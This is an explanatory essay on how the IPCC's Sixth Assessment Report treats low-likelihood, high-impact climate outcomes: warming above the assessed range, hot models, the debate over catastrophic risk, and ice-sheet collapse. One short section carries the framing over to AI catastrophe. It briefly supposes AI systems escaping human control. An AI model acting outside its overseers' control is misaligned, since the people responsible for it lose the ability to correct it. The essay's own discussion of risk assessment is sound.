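# Low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes in the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report as a model for describing AI catastrophe

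## What the IPCC means by a low-likelihood, high-impact outcome

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that assesses scientific knowledge about climate change for governments. It published its first assessment in 1990. Its authors do no new research for the IPCC, but review published studies and judge how well they support each conclusion. Hundreds of other scientists and experts comment on the drafts, as do governments. The IPCC's three Working Groups cover the physical science of the climate (Working Group I), the impacts of climate change and adaptation to it (Working Group II), and ways of limiting it (Working Group III).

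Working Group I completed its part of the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report (AR6) in August 2021. In the opening chapter, *Framing, Context and Methods*, Chen, Rojas and colleagues announced an increased focus on "low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes". These are developments they did not expect but could not rule out, such as the rapid collapse of an ice sheet or the shutdown of a major ocean circulation. The preface lists them among the volume's key new topics.

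### Likelihood and confidence

Likelihood is the IPCC's verbal scale for probability. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. "Unlikely" means at most 33%, "very unlikely" at most 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%. "About as likely as not" covers 33% to 66%. The bands overlap, so an outcome with a 5% chance is both unlikely and very unlikely. The IPCC also applies these terms to ranges. It judges a "very likely range" at least 90% likely to contain the true value, and a "likely range" at least 66% likely to do so. Chen and colleagues give 0.0–0.2°C as the likely range for the warming that people caused between about 1750 and the second half of the nineteenth century, which leaves up to about a one-in-three chance that the true value lies outside that range.

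Confidence is a rating of how well a finding is supported, and it can't be converted into a probability. The IPCC uses five levels, from very low to very high, and authors choose one by weighing the evidence and the agreement about it. For example, Chen and colleagues have high confidence that warming now stands out from natural variability over virtually all land regions. They have only medium confidence in their estimate of the warming before 1850, because there is less evidence for that period.

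Working Group I authors make likelihood statements only about findings in which they have high or very high confidence, unless they indicate otherwise. A process that scientists understand poorly therefore often gets no likelihood term, however much damage it could do. Authors can sometimes widen a range until they are confident in it, but a wider range is less useful for deciding what to prepare for.

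### Why the greatest risk can lie in the tail

A very likely range leaves out up to 10% of the probability, and earlier IPCC reports concentrated on outcomes inside such ranges. In the Fifth Assessment Report, Working Group I also covered only physical hazards and left the rest of risk assessment to others. For AR6, all three Working Groups adopted one definition of risk: the potential for adverse consequences for human or ecological systems. Under this definition, ranking futures by probability alone is no longer enough. The IPCC explained in the draft of Chapter 1 that it sent to governments before publication that the greatest risk need not come with the most probable outcome, and will often come with an improbable one.

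A small invented example shows how this can happen. The losses are in arbitrary units.

| Outcome | Probability | Loss if it occurs | Probability × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 20% | 2 | 0.4 |
| Middle | 60% | 10 | 6.0 |
| Severe | 15% | 30 | 4.5 |
| Extreme | 5% | 200 | 10.0 |

The middle outcome is by far the most probable. The extreme outcome is a twelfth as probable but causes twenty times the loss, so it accounts for 10.0 of the 20.9 units of expected loss. A scientist who described only the other outcomes would be right 95% of the time but would leave out almost half of the expected loss.

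An extreme outcome does not always contribute the most to expected loss. If the loss in the last row were 50 units, probability times loss would be 2.5, and the middle outcome would contribute more. The tail contributes the most only where losses grow faster than probabilities shrink, and that has to be shown. Multiplying probability by loss also simplifies what the IPCC means by risk. In its framework, climate risk arises from a hazard together with the exposure and vulnerability of the people or ecosystems in its path, and each of these can be uncertain in both size and probability.

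The IPCC illustrated the argument with climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. It combined high, middle and low values of sensitivity with several emissions pathways and with earlier judgements of how risks rise with temperature. In the government draft, the IPCC said that even a medium emissions pathway could bring high levels of additional risk if sensitivity is near the top of its very likely range.

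### The kinds of outcome that AR6 set apart

Section 1.4.4 of the draft distinguished two types. A low-likelihood, high-warming scenario describes the climate if climate sensitivity is very high. A low-likelihood, high-impact event has a small chance of occurring but would do great harm to society or ecosystems if it did.

The IPCC has different grounds for using "low-likelihood" to describe extreme values of climate sensitivity and the collapse of an ice sheet. For climate sensitivity, it had assessed a probability distribution, with a very likely range of 2.0–5.0°C, and in a figure caption it treats values outside that range as low-likelihood outcomes. The range was drawn to leave little probability outside it, so anyone who accepts the distribution must accept that those values are improbable. There is no such cutoff for the collapse of an ice sheet. Chen and colleagues note that the sea-level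 chapter found deep uncertainty in the processes that could make the ice unstable.

Chen and colleagues take the IPCC's definition of deep uncertainty from a 2019 special report on the ocean and the frozen parts of the Earth. Deep uncertainty exists when experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, at least one of three things: the right conceptual model of how the system works, the probability distributions for its key variables, or how to weigh and value the alternative outcomes. The third concerns values rather than physics, so two experts could agree on every probability and still face deep uncertainty because they disagree about what would count as a good result. Chen and colleagues also concede that the standard scales include no way to mark a case as deeply uncertain. The closest term, "low confidence", rates the support for a particular finding but does not show whether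 the experts lack a model, a distribution or agreement on how to value the outcomes.

A physical climate storyline is a self-consistent account of how the climate, or a single weather event, could unfold over hours to decades. Researchers start from an assumption, such as a particular shift in atmospheric circulation, and work out what would follow for rainfall in a given region. They assign no probability to the assumption. The resulting conditional statement can be well founded even when nobody knows how probable the assumption is. In the draft, the IPCC argued that storylines help with high-impact events because a probabilistic treatment would hide how such events unfold. IPCC reports also use "storyline" in a separate sense, for narratives of how populations, economies and emissions might develop.

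The draft used "surprise" both for events that scientists understand well but consider improbable and for events that nobody could predict with present knowledge. Its examples include a series of major volcanic eruptions and a nuclear war, either of which would cool the planet substantially. They also include the discovery of the ozone hole, which surprised scientists even though they already knew some of the relevant chemistry. Assessors can write a storyline about eruptions but not about a mechanism that no one has imagined, so a list of high-impact outcomes is never complete.

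### Low probability and unknown probability

The IPCC changed its central definition shortly before publication. The government draft of Chapter 1 defined low-likelihood, high-impact events as those "whose probability of occurrence is low" and whose potential impacts are high. In the published chapter, Chen and colleagues broadened this to outcomes or events whose probability is "low or not well known (as in the context of deep uncertainty)" and whose impacts could be high. Reisinger, Cammarano and colleagues use the same wording in the *Glossary* for AR6's Synthesis Report.

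In a list of corrections, the IPCC ordered that the new text replace the old definition in Chapter 1. According to a matching list, which includes a change to the definition in the *Technical Summary* (2021), such edits were made for consistency with the approved Summary for Policymakers, the short document that governments agree on line by line. The replacement also softened the definition. The published version replaced the draft's point that the greatest risks might not come with the most expected outcome with the milder statement that low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes "may therefore constitute material risks".

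Adding "or not well known" widened the category a good deal, because an outcome can have an unknown probability without being improbable. Calling an outcome improbable requires evidence. The chance of rolling four sixes in a row with a fair die is 1 in 1,296, and people can call that improbable because they know how a fair die behaves. If they suspect that someone has loaded the die but do not know how, they have no grounds for calling four sixes either improbable or probable.

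Suppose the probability of the extreme outcome in the table is not 5% but somewhere between 0.5% and 10%, and nobody can narrow it further. Its expected loss is then anywhere from 1 to 20, so it could be a minor item or could outweigh the other three rows combined by nearly two to one. The label "low-likelihood" would be defensible across the whole range, since even 10% counts as very unlikely on the IPCC's scale, but a planner could learn almost nothing from it about how much to spend on protection. Another study should change a well-supported low probability only a little, whereas it may move an unknown one a long way in either direction.

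In 2021, *High-impact risks from climate tipping elements*, part of the research summary *10 New Insights in Climate Science*, warned that the probabilities behind the IPCC's term are poorly constrained, not necessarily low. In November 2025, 73 scientists met in Paris to prepare for the IPCC's Seventh Assessment Report. Hansen, van der Wel and colleagues (2026), in *Earth system high-impact events, tipping points and their consequences*, record a consensus that "low likelihood" wrongly suggests that the IPCC has assessed the probability and found it low. The participants proposed "High Impact Potential events" instead, for events whose probability is not well known but whose consequences would be severe on a regional to global scale.

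That proposal leaves open what to call an outcome whose probability has been assessed as low, such as a climate sensitivity above 5°C. *Insights from Climate Tipping Point Science for the Forthcoming IPCC Seventh Assessment* (Stocker, Belcher and colleagues, 2026) describes the workshop's recommendation somewhat differently, as separate definitions for low and unknown likelihoods. It also gives a reason for dropping "low" that applies even when the likelihood is known: an outcome that was improbable when the IPCC labelled it may become more likely as the planet warms. Separate definitions seem better because they preserve the distinction between low and unknown likelihoods, which a single new name would lose, and require authors to decide which applies. The broad AR6 category does have the advantage of grouping outcomes that deserve a planner's attention for the same reason, the size of their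 consequences. The IPCC has not endorsed the workshop's conclusions, and its planned chapter on the subject for the next assessment still has "low-likelihood high-impact events" in its title.

### From climate to AI

The gravest risks from artificial intelligence are similarly difficult to describe. AI catastrophe is harm from AI on the scale of mass death, human extinction or the permanent disempowerment of humanity. Loss of control means that AI systems act outside anyone's control and people cannot readily regain it. Either could occur without the other. People could use AI systems they control to kill on a vast scale, and a system that escaped control might do only limited damage before it failed.

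Published probabilities of AI catastrophe differ so widely that calling it low-likelihood in the ordinary sense would mean taking a side. It fits the other half of the IPCC's definition, which covers outcomes whose probability is not well known. It also appears to meet the test for deep uncertainty, since experts do not agree on a model of how a catastrophe would happen or on the probabilities to put into one. It is still unclear whether the methods the IPCC applied to ice sheets and ocean currents, which have a physical history that scientists can study, would work as well for a technology that people are still building.

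## Warming above the assessed range

Equilibrium climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The full warming takes centuries or longer to emerge. In AR6, the IPCC gave a best estimate of 3°C, a likely range of 2.5–4°C, and a very likely range of 2–5°C.

The very likely range implies a rough upper limit on the probability that sensitivity exceeds 5°C. There is at most a 10% chance that sensitivity lies outside the range, and that includes values below it as well as above. The IPCC treated the ends of the range as the 5th and 95th percentiles, which leaves about 5% for values above 5°C. This limit is rough because the IPCC had only medium confidence in the upper end of the range, compared with high confidence in the lower end and the best estimate.

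### How the IPCC arrived at 5°C

The IPCC used four lines of evidence to estimate climate sensitivity. The physics of individual feedbacks, which are processes that amplify or damp warming, gave a very likely range of 2.1–7.7°C. The warming measured since the nineteenth century set a lower limit but no upper one. Evidence from past climates, such as the last ice age, indicated that values above 8°C were extremely unlikely. The tightest upper limit, 5°C, came from emergent constraints, which are statistical relationships across many climate models between each model's sensitivity and something scientists can observe, such as warming since the 1970s.

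The combined range can be narrower than most of the ranges that go into it. If one line of evidence makes 6°C improbable, then 6°C is improbable even if another line cannot rule it out, and it is less probable still if a second independent line also makes it improbable. The four lines are not fully independent, since they share some models and temperature records, so the IPCC added some uncertainty to the limit from emergent constraints. It also noted that a statistical combination of the other three lines put the 95th percentile close to 5°C.

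The Sixth Assessment Report considers whether to treat climate sensitivity as deeply uncertain and concludes that this is unnecessary, because it is improbable that all the lines of evidence are biased together and the result does not depend on any one of them.

The range covers only how much the planet warms in response to a given amount of carbon dioxide. If drying forests and thawing soils released more carbon than scientists expect, the planet could become hotter than projected for a given path of human emissions, even with a sensitivity of 3°C.

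### How the IPCC built the storylines

AR6 has two accounts of a world that warms more than expected, a short one in Box TS.3 of the IPCC's *Climate Change 2021* (2021) and a longer one in section 4.8 of the IPCC's *Future Global Climate*, one of the chapters that the box summarises. Both use simulations from CMIP6, the sixth round of a project that collects results from climate-modelling centres around the world. The centres contribute the models they have, not a sample designed for estimating probabilities, so if a fifth of the models run very hot, that doesn't mean the planet has a 20% chance of warming that much.

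Section 4.8 of the Sixth Assessment Report starts from a fixed amount of warming for 2081–2100. Its high-warming storyline is the average of the five models whose global warming came closest to the top of the very likely range. Its very-high-warming storyline is the average of models whose warming exceeded that range. There were five of these under very high emissions. Under low emissions, the section lists four, although the caption in Box TS.3 gives five. The section compares both storylines with a best estimate, which is the average pattern of warming across all the models, scaled to the most probable global figure.

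The IPCC also tried a simpler method, scaling the average pattern up to the top of the range. This assumes that regional warming keeps rising in proportion to global warming. The assumption works well for modest warming, but the IPCC acknowledged that it is hard to test at higher levels. The two methods agreed better under very high emissions than under low emissions.

The five models near the top of the range under very high emissions are also not all independent, because they include two versions of an American model, CESM2, and two of a French one, CNRM-CM6-1. An error in code shared by two versions would appear in both, and averaging would not remove it.

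### What the storylines contain

The table gives warming by 2081–2100 relative to 1995–2014. SSP1-2.6 and SSP5-8.5 are the IPCC's labels for its low and very high emissions scenarios.

| | Low emissions (SSP1-2.6) | Very high emissions (SSP5-8.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate, global | 0.9°C | 3.5°C |
| Top of very likely range, global | 1.5°C | 4.8°C |
| High-warming storyline, land | 2–3°C over much of Eurasia and North America | More than 6°C over most land outside the tropics |
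| High-warming storyline, Arctic | More than 4°C | More than 10°C |
| Very-high-warming storyline, land | More than 3°C in the northern middle and high latitudes | More than 8°C over parts of Amazonia, more than 6°C over most other tropical land |

Under very high emissions, Arctic warming is about 30% above the best estimate. Under low emissions, warming over Eurasia and North America is about 40% above the best estimate.

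Box TS.3 also includes a result about carbon budgets that matters more for policy. A carbon budget is the total carbon dioxide that people can still emit while keeping warming below some level with a stated probability. The IPCC found that even if the world kept to a budget that would likely limit warming to 2°C, a low-likelihood, high-warming storyline would bring 2.5°C or more. This is consistent with the budget, because "likely" allows up to a one-in-three chance of exceeding 2°C. The storyline also indicates how far above 2°C warming could go.

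Rainfall is harder to describe. In the high-warming storyline under very high emissions, changes in annual rainfall are about 30–40% larger than in the best estimate. Rainfall increases by more than 30% in many regions north of 50°N and, depending on the season, decreases by more than 30% around the Mediterranean. But in parts of Australia, West Africa and India, some models project increases and others decreases, and averaging them hides this difference. The models that warm most also do not always project the largest changes in rainfall.

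A planner who wants to see the worst case for each place might prefer the IPCC's maps of high and low local rainfall estimates. However, the IPCC warned that neither the high nor the low estimates form a pattern that could physically occur, because neighbouring points can come from different simulations. Each simulation in the storyline is internally consistent, but because it is a single simulation, it does not show the worst case everywhere.

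### What a sensitivity above 5°C would require

In Box TS.3, the IPCC listed what would have to be true for the real climate sensitivity to exceed 5°C:

- Aerosols, the small particles in polluted air, have cooled the planet strongly and so hidden much of the warming from greenhouse gases. Alternatively, or in addition, the pattern of sea-surface warming shifts in a way that strengthens feedbacks, so that past warming understates what is to come.
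- Clouds amplify warming strongly, for instance by reflecting less sunlight as the planet heats.
- Reconstructions of past climates are substantially biased. Otherwise, the evidence from ice ages and earlier warm periods would count heavily against so high a sensitivity.

It judged each of these developments either unlikely or very unlikely, but ruled none of them out.

The Sixth Assessment Report does not multiply these judgements together. The result would have told readers little, because the chance of all three conditions occurring depends heavily on how they are related. "Unlikely" allows a probability of up to 33%. If each condition has a 33% chance, the chance of all three is about 4% (0.33 × 0.33 × 0.33) if they are independent and 33% if they always occur together.

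| How the three conditions are related | Each has a 33% chance | Each has a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| They never all occur together | 0% | 0% |
| They are independent | 3.6% | 0.1% |
| Two always occur together, the other is independent | 10.9% | 1% |
| All three always occur together | 33% | 10% |

The 33% for the first condition may be too low, since either aerosol cooling or a shift in sea-surface patterns could satisfy it. If each has an independent 33% chance, the chance of at least one is about 55%, and the chance of meeting all three conditions rises from about 4% to 6%. But the conditions are necessary and may not be sufficient. All three could hold and sensitivity could still be 4.8°C.

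Some dependence seems probable. Many climate models combine a high sensitivity with strong aerosol cooling, which lets them reproduce the warming observed since 1850. Similarly, given how much the real planet has warmed, learning that cloud feedback was strong would be a reason to raise estimates of aerosol cooling. It would also be a reason to trust the reconstructions of past climates less.

The 4% happens to be close to the 5% that the assessed range leaves above 5°C, but it does not confirm that figure. The 4% is calculated by assuming independence and using the highest value that "unlikely" permits. The 5% comes from weighing the evidence on sensitivity directly.

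### What a storyline gains and loses

A storyline carries no joint probability, so it can be written without settling how its conditions are related. Researchers can also use the list of conditions to decide what to study. For example, aerosol cooling shrinks as countries clean up their air, and the warming that follows should help to show how strong that cooling was. In section 4.8, the IPCC also proposed that planners use storylines to test whether their adaptation measures would cope if climate change proved more severe than the likely range suggests.

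Planners can't decide how much to spend from a storyline alone. A water company that reads about a 30% fall in Mediterranean rainfall can check whether its reservoirs would be large enough. But to work out whether a bigger reservoir is worth the money, it needs some idea of how probable that fall is, because 0.1% and 33% would justify very different budgets.

For climate sensitivity, this loss is limited, because the storylines come from the tail of a distribution that the IPCC had already assessed, and a reader can use that distribution to find an upper bound on their probability. The IPCC did this in section 4.8, where it called the very-high-warming storyline "extremely unlikely", its term for a probability of at most 5%. In Box TS.3, the IPCC recommended the hot models for building storylines "even in the absence of a quantitative assessment of likelihood". Both statements are defensible,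 but a policymaker who read only the box would have to work out the upper bound themselves.

### Should anyone use models that run too hot?

About 20% of CMIP6 models have a climate sensitivity of 5°C or more, according to the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather in Climate Foresight's *The “hot model” problem*. This is partly because modelling centres corrected known errors in how they simulated clouds that contain both ice and liquid water, which raised the sensitivity of some models.

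The IPCC compared the hot models with past climates. These models can match observed warming over the whole period since 1850, partly because strong aerosol cooling offsets their high sensitivity. For the period since the 1970s, when that offset matters less, they generally simulate more warming than occurred. Only a few hot models had simulated the last ice age or earlier warm periods, and those gave temperatures outside the ranges scientists infer from the evidence.

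For these reasons, the IPCC produced AR6's projections of global temperature with simple models adjusted to fit the assessed range of sensitivity, instead of taking them directly from the average of the climate models, as it had in earlier reports. But it did not reject any climate model solely because its sensitivity was high or low. It argued that models outside the range give useful examples of "tail risk" because each simulates a complete and physically consistent climate.

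In *Climate simulations*, a comment in *Nature*, Hausfather and colleagues (2022) urged other researchers to follow the IPCC and weight models by how well they reproduce other evidence. Many were still averaging all the models equally. Climate Foresight describes one study that projected a mass extinction of ocean species after 18°C of warming by 2300. In *Too Hot To Be True*, a presentation to climate-impact modellers, Lange (2022) pointed out that CMIP6 models warm faster than the previous round's, so simulated impacts arrive earlier and are larger by 2100.

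These researchers cannot simply switch to the IPCC's adjusted temperatures. Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle hot models* explains that studies of impacts often need daily extremes or rainfall for a particular region, which only full climate models supply. One solution is to describe impacts at a given level of warming instead of in a given year. A hot model reaches 2°C too soon, but its simulation of a 2°C world may still be usable. Hausfather and colleagues wrote that the world "largely looks the same at 2°C", however it gets there.

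The geographer Mike Hulme objected to that sentence in a reply in *Nature*, *Climate alone won't define future worlds*. He argued that two worlds at 2°C could differ radically in their politics, economies and technology, and that those differences would have little to do with the climate. His objection doesn't weaken the case against hot models, but it matters for describing harm, because harm depends on the people exposed as well as on the temperature.

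*Is equilibrium climate sensitivity clouding our judgement* (2024) acknowledges that many scientists hesitate to believe the hot models, but argues that they are still useful for asking "what if" climate sensitivity is very high.

The two positions can be reconciled. Averaging hot models into a central projection gives them weight as predictions, and the evidence from past climates is a good reason not to do that. Hot models can still be used in a clearly labelled storyline, which does not treat them as predictions. The harder problem is that a model can run hot for the wrong reason. If the real climate turned out to be very sensitive because of some other process, the warming might follow a different pattern from the one mapped in AR6.

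### Does the IPCC neglect catastrophic warming?

In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) argued that scientists had dangerously neglected the possibility that climate change could cause worldwide societal collapse or even human extinction. They cited a text analysis of IPCC reports, which found that warming of 3°C or more received less coverage than its likelihood warranted. They blamed this neglect on the focus on the Paris Agreement's 1.5°C and 2°C targets, a scientific culture that avoids drama, and the IPCC's need for consensus.

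Kemp and colleagues also put the chance of a sensitivity above 4.5°C at 18%, which is hard to reconcile with AR6. If the probability outside AR6's likely range of 2.5–4°C is split about evenly, roughly 17% lies above 4°C, so the chance of exceeding 4.5°C should be smaller. The discrepancy does not invalidate their argument, which rests mainly on how much damage extreme warming could cause. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of threats to humanity's survival, takes AR6's narrower range as a sign that global catastrophe is less likely than it had seemed, but adds that feedbacks such as methane from thawing permafrost leave substantial uncertainty.

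In *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022) agreed that scientists should study catastrophic scenarios but denied that scientists neglect them. They found that the highest emissions scenarios account for roughly half of scenario mentions in recent IPCC reports on impacts, although many experts now consider those scenarios implausible. For a more plausible high-end scenario, SSP2-4.5, they cited a very likely warming range of 2.1–3.5°C by 2100 and projected losses of about 2% to 15% of global economic output. They also warned that exaggerated fears can do harm, as when predictions of catastrophic overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s contributed to programmes of forced sterilisation and abortion.

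Burgess and colleagues counted the names of emissions scenarios, while the text analysis counted levels of warming. For example, a study that uses SSP5-8.5 to estimate crop yields in 2040 mentions a very high emissions scenario but does not examine a very hot world. In *Reply to Burgess et al* (2022), Kemp and colleagues made a similar point and added that the temperatures associated with those scenarios could still occur under lower emissions if the Earth responded more strongly than expected.

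Box TS.3 partly supports each side. Its most dramatic figures, such as 10°C of Arctic warming, depend on the emissions scenario that Burgess and colleagues reject, but the finding that warming could reach 2.5°C or more within a 2°C carbon budget does not.

In their reply, Kemp and colleagues also calculated a probability of catastrophe. They divided the risk into five layers: emissions, the Earth system's response, the impacts, the fragility of societies and the human response. If disaster can arise in any layer, and each layer has an independent 99% chance of avoiding it, the chance of avoiding it in all five is 0.99⁵, or about 95%, which leaves about a 5% chance of catastrophe.

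A tendency for failures to occur together lowers the total probability here, because one failure is enough. The same tendency raises the total for climate sensitivity, where several things must all go wrong. If all five layers always failed together, the chance of catastrophe would be 1%, not 5%. Kemp and colleagues acknowledged that the layers are not independent, but the 99% is also an assumption, as is the idea that one failure is enough. High emissions, for example, kill people only if the later layers also go badly. The 5% therefore illustrates how small risks can add up and is not an estimate of the danger.

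Another criticism was that research into catastrophe could make climate change seem unsolvable to the public and so discourage action. Bhowmik, McCaffrey and Rooney Varga (2022) raised this concern in *From Climate Endgame to Climate Long Game*, although they supported such research. Kemp and colleagues answered in *Reply to Bhowmik et al* (2022) that studying extreme risks does not conflict with democratic climate action.

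## Ice-sheet collapse and sea-level rise

The IPCC had several conflicting probability distributions for the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica and no firm grounds for choosing among them. It therefore could not take its storylines from the upper tail of a single distribution, as it could for climate sensitivity.

Sea level rises because seawater expands as it warms and because glaciers and ice sheets lose ice to the ocean. Scientists can account for past rise well, since the separate contributions add up to the total observed between 1901 and 2018. RealClimate (2021), a website run by climate scientists, called this match an important consistency check. Future rise is much less certain, mainly because of Antarctica. *The Paris Climate Agreement and future sea level rise from Antarctica* (DeConto, Pollard and colleagues, 2021) reports that Antarctica holds enough ice to raise global sea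 level by 58 m. West Antarctic ice accounts for about 5 m of that and sits in a basin that is more than 2.5 km below sea level in places.

### How an ice sheet could become unstable

Much of Antarctica's ice rests on bedrock near the coast and extends out to sea as a floating ice shelf. The line where it begins to float is the grounding line. A shelf that fills a bay or catches on a shallow patch of seabed holds back the ice behind it, an effect called buttressing. Losing a shelf adds almost nothing to sea level directly, because the shelf is already afloat, but the ice on land then flows faster into the sea.

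Marine ice-sheet instability can occur where the bed slopes downward inland:

1. Warm water or warm air thins a shelf or breaks it up, and the ice behind it speeds up.
2. That ice thins until its edge floats, so the grounding line moves inland.
3. Because the bed is deeper there, the ice at the new grounding line is thicker.
4. Thicker ice flows out faster, which causes more thinning and further retreat.

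The retreat continues until the grounding line reaches a bed that slopes upward or a new shelf provides enough buttressing. Chapter 9 of the IPCC's *AR6 WGI Report* (2021) assigns medium confidence to simulations of this feedback, but low confidence to projections of the melting and shelf break-up that would start it. In simulations that removed every Antarctic ice shelf and prevented any from growing back, Antarctica raised sea level by 2–10 m over 500 years, mostly in the first century or two. This is an extreme test, since the IPCC does not expect widespread loss of ice shelves before 2100.

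Marine ice-cliff instability involves breaking ice instead of flowing ice:

1. A shelf collapses quickly, for example because meltwater fills its crevasses and forces them open, a process called hydrofracturing.
2. This exposes a cliff of grounded ice. Seawater presses against the lower part, but nothing supports the part above the water.
3. If the cliff is tall enough, the stress from its own weight exceeds the strength of the ice, and the face collapses.
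4. Where the bed deepens inland, the next face is taller, so it collapses too.

Water depth matters because floating ice has only about a tenth of its thickness above the surface. A glacier front that is just about to float stands roughly 70 m above the sea in 600 m of water and about 145 m above it in 1,200 m. At the same depth, a front that rests more heavily on the bed is taller.

Nobody knows exactly how tall an ice cliff can be before it collapses. DeConto and colleagues report that flawless ice might support a cliff of more than 500 m, ordinary glacier ice about 200 m, and ice with deep crevasses 100 m or less. The tallest ice cliffs today are about 100 m high. *Modeling ice cliff stability using a new Mohr-Coulomb-based phase field fracture model* (2025) lists earlier estimates that range from 100 m for crevassed ice to 285 m for undamaged ice.

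There are few real examples of ice-cliff collapse. In 2002, the Larsen B ice shelf on the Antarctic Peninsula collapsed after meltwater covered it. Crane Glacier, which had fed the shelf, tripled its speed, formed a 100 m cliff and retreated. Jakobshavn, a glacier in Greenland, has retreated more than 12 km since it lost its shelf in the late 1990s. But the IPCC warned that Greenland's glaciers might not represent Antarctica's, and noted that steep cliffs in Greenland commonly develop short floating extensions instead of collapsing catastrophically. At the time of AR6, only one ice-sheet model included the cliff mechanism.

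### What earlier reports left out

In its Fourth Assessment Report (2007), the IPCC projected sea-level rise of 0.18–0.59 m by the 2090s. This range excluded future rapid changes in ice flow because there was too little research to estimate them. The IPCC explained in the accompanying text that the rise could be 0.1–0.2 m higher if ice loss grew in step with temperature, and that it could not give an upper bound. A reader who saw only the range could easily have mistaken 0.59 m for an upper bound.

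The Fifth Assessment Report of 2013 included some changes in ice flow. Its likely range for sea-level rise by 2100 under very high emissions was 0.49–0.95 m, measured from AR6's baseline, the 1995–2014 average. For lack of research, the report assumed that ice flow into the sea would be the same under every emissions scenario. It also projected more snowfall on Antarctica as the air warmed. As a result, it projected a slightly smaller contribution from Antarctica under very high emissions than under low emissions.

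The IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report left the collapse of ice resting on bedrock below sea level out of its likely range for sea-level rise. It stated with medium confidence that such a collapse would add no more than "several tenths of a meter" this century. Stammer (2019) pointed out that this was the report's only guidance on a high-end rise by 2100 and that users had to interpret it for themselves. A coastal engineer could reasonably have read that phrase as 0.2 m or 0.6 m.

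For its 2019 special report on the ocean and frozen regions, the IPCC had five newer studies that simulated the flow of marine ice sheets. Its likely range, adjusted in the same way, rose to 0.58–1.07 m. The IPCC left out ice-cliff instability, mainly because ice shelves broke up decades earlier in the one model that included it than other research suggested. It presented estimates from structured expert judgement for comparison, but did not use them in the headline range.

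These changes affected the upper end of the projections more than the middle. Slangen (2022) compared the 2013, 2019 and 2021 projections and found that their medians agreed well.

### AR6's two projections

AR6's headline projection under very high emissions is a likely sea-level rise of 0.63–1.01 m by 2100, with a median of 0.77 m. This range covers only processes that the IPCC could project with at least medium confidence. A separate low-confidence projection adds ice-cliff instability and whatever other processes experts considered in their estimates.

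| Rise since 1995–2014, very high emissions | 2100 | 2150 |
|---|---|---|
| Headline likely range | 0.63–1.01 m | 1.0–1.9 m |
| Low-confidence projection, 17th–83rd percentiles | 0.6–1.6 m | 1.0–4.8 m |
| Low-confidence projection, 5th–95th percentiles | 0.5–2.3 m | 0.9–5.4 m |

The IPCC gave no very likely range for sea-level rise because the processes it could not project with confidence might add substantially to the total. Readers therefore cannot estimate the chance of an extreme rise as they can for climate sensitivity. The processes included in the headline range have up to about a one-in-three chance of producing a rise outside it, and the chance that other processes will add more is unknown.

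### The ice-cliff model

The model that DeConto and colleagues used was one of the two sources for the low-confidence projection. Two especially uncertain quantities in the model were how readily meltwater breaks up ice shelves and how fast a tall cliff can retreat. They tried 196 combinations of values and kept those that passed three tests. The ice loss observed between 1992 and 2017 was matched by 163 combinations. Of those, 119 also matched Antarctica's estimated contribution to sea level about 129,000 years ago, in the last warm period between ice ages, and 109 of the 119 also matched estimates for the mid-Pliocene, about three million years ago.

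Under very high emissions, the median Antarctic contribution in these 109 simulations was 0.34 m by 2100, 1 m by 2125 and 9.6 m by 2300. An earlier version of the model had projected 0.64–1.05 m by 2100. The new figure was lower because the simulations used improved physics and a climate projection in which surface melting began about 25 years later.

DeConto and colleagues found that their model could reproduce recent ice loss without cliff collapse, but not the much larger losses during warm periods in the distant past. They took this as evidence for cliff collapse. The IPCC was less convinced, because other researchers had reproduced the losses in those warm periods without it. DeConto and colleagues' model might need cliff collapse only because it lacks some other process that speeds up ice loss.

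The percentiles from these simulations are also hard to interpret as probabilities. Each combination of values either passed or failed the tests, and all those that passed counted equally. The 83rd percentile is therefore the value that 83% of the passing simulations stayed below, and it depends partly on which combinations the researchers chose to try. They checked their central estimates with a more rigorous statistical method, but the extremes matter more for a worst case.

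### Asking the experts

The other source was structured expert judgement, a formal method for collecting and combining experts' probability estimates. In 2018, Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues held a two-day workshop in the United States and another in the United Kingdom, with 22 experts in total. They reported the results in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019).

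The experts estimated the effects of snowfall, of meltwater runoff and of ice flowing into the sea, separately for Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica. They did this for 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300, assuming warming by 2100 of either 2°C or 5°C above pre-industrial levels. *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks* (2024) includes one of the questions, which was how many millimetres each process in Greenland would contribute by 2100 if the planet warmed by 5°C. The experts answered with a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile.

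The organisers also asked the experts test questions from their own field, to which the organisers could find the answers. They gave more weight to experts whose ranges contained the right answers about as often as they should and were narrow enough to be informative, regardless of the experts' reputations. Weighting estimates this way generally works better than weighting them equally.

Unusually, the experts in the study also estimated how the processes were related. Suppose two processes each have a 5% chance of an extreme outcome. If they are independent, the chance that both are extreme is 0.25%. If one being extreme gives the other a 50% chance of being extreme too, the chance of both rises to 2.5%. The standard statistical model of dependence does not capture this because it treats the most extreme outcomes as independent, however closely the processes are otherwise related. Accounting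 for dependence raised the estimates by roughly 15%.

| Ice sheets' contribution by 2100 | Median | 17th–83rd percentiles | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2°C of warming | 0.26 m | 0.12–0.53 m | 0.81 m |
| 5°C of warming | 0.51 m | 0.22–1.12 m | 1.78 m |

Bamber and colleagues estimated that, with 5°C of warming, ice sheets, melting glaciers and the expansion of seawater would together raise sea level by more than 2 m at the 95th percentile. They recommended that planners consider scenarios above 2 m.

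With 5°C of warming, Greenland supplies about half of the ice sheets' mean contribution to sea-level rise in 2100. But in the worst tenth of outcomes, Antarctica supplies 1.34 m of the mean 1.94 m. This fits the idea that melting produces a moderate rise, while an extreme rise requires Antarctic ice to become unstable.

The IPCC had low confidence in these estimates because some experts may have included processes that nobody can yet quantify, and because no one had examined their reasoning in detail. The test questions do not solve this problem, because they measure how well experts judge their own uncertainty about known quantities, and that skill may not carry over to an ice-sheet collapse that nobody has observed.

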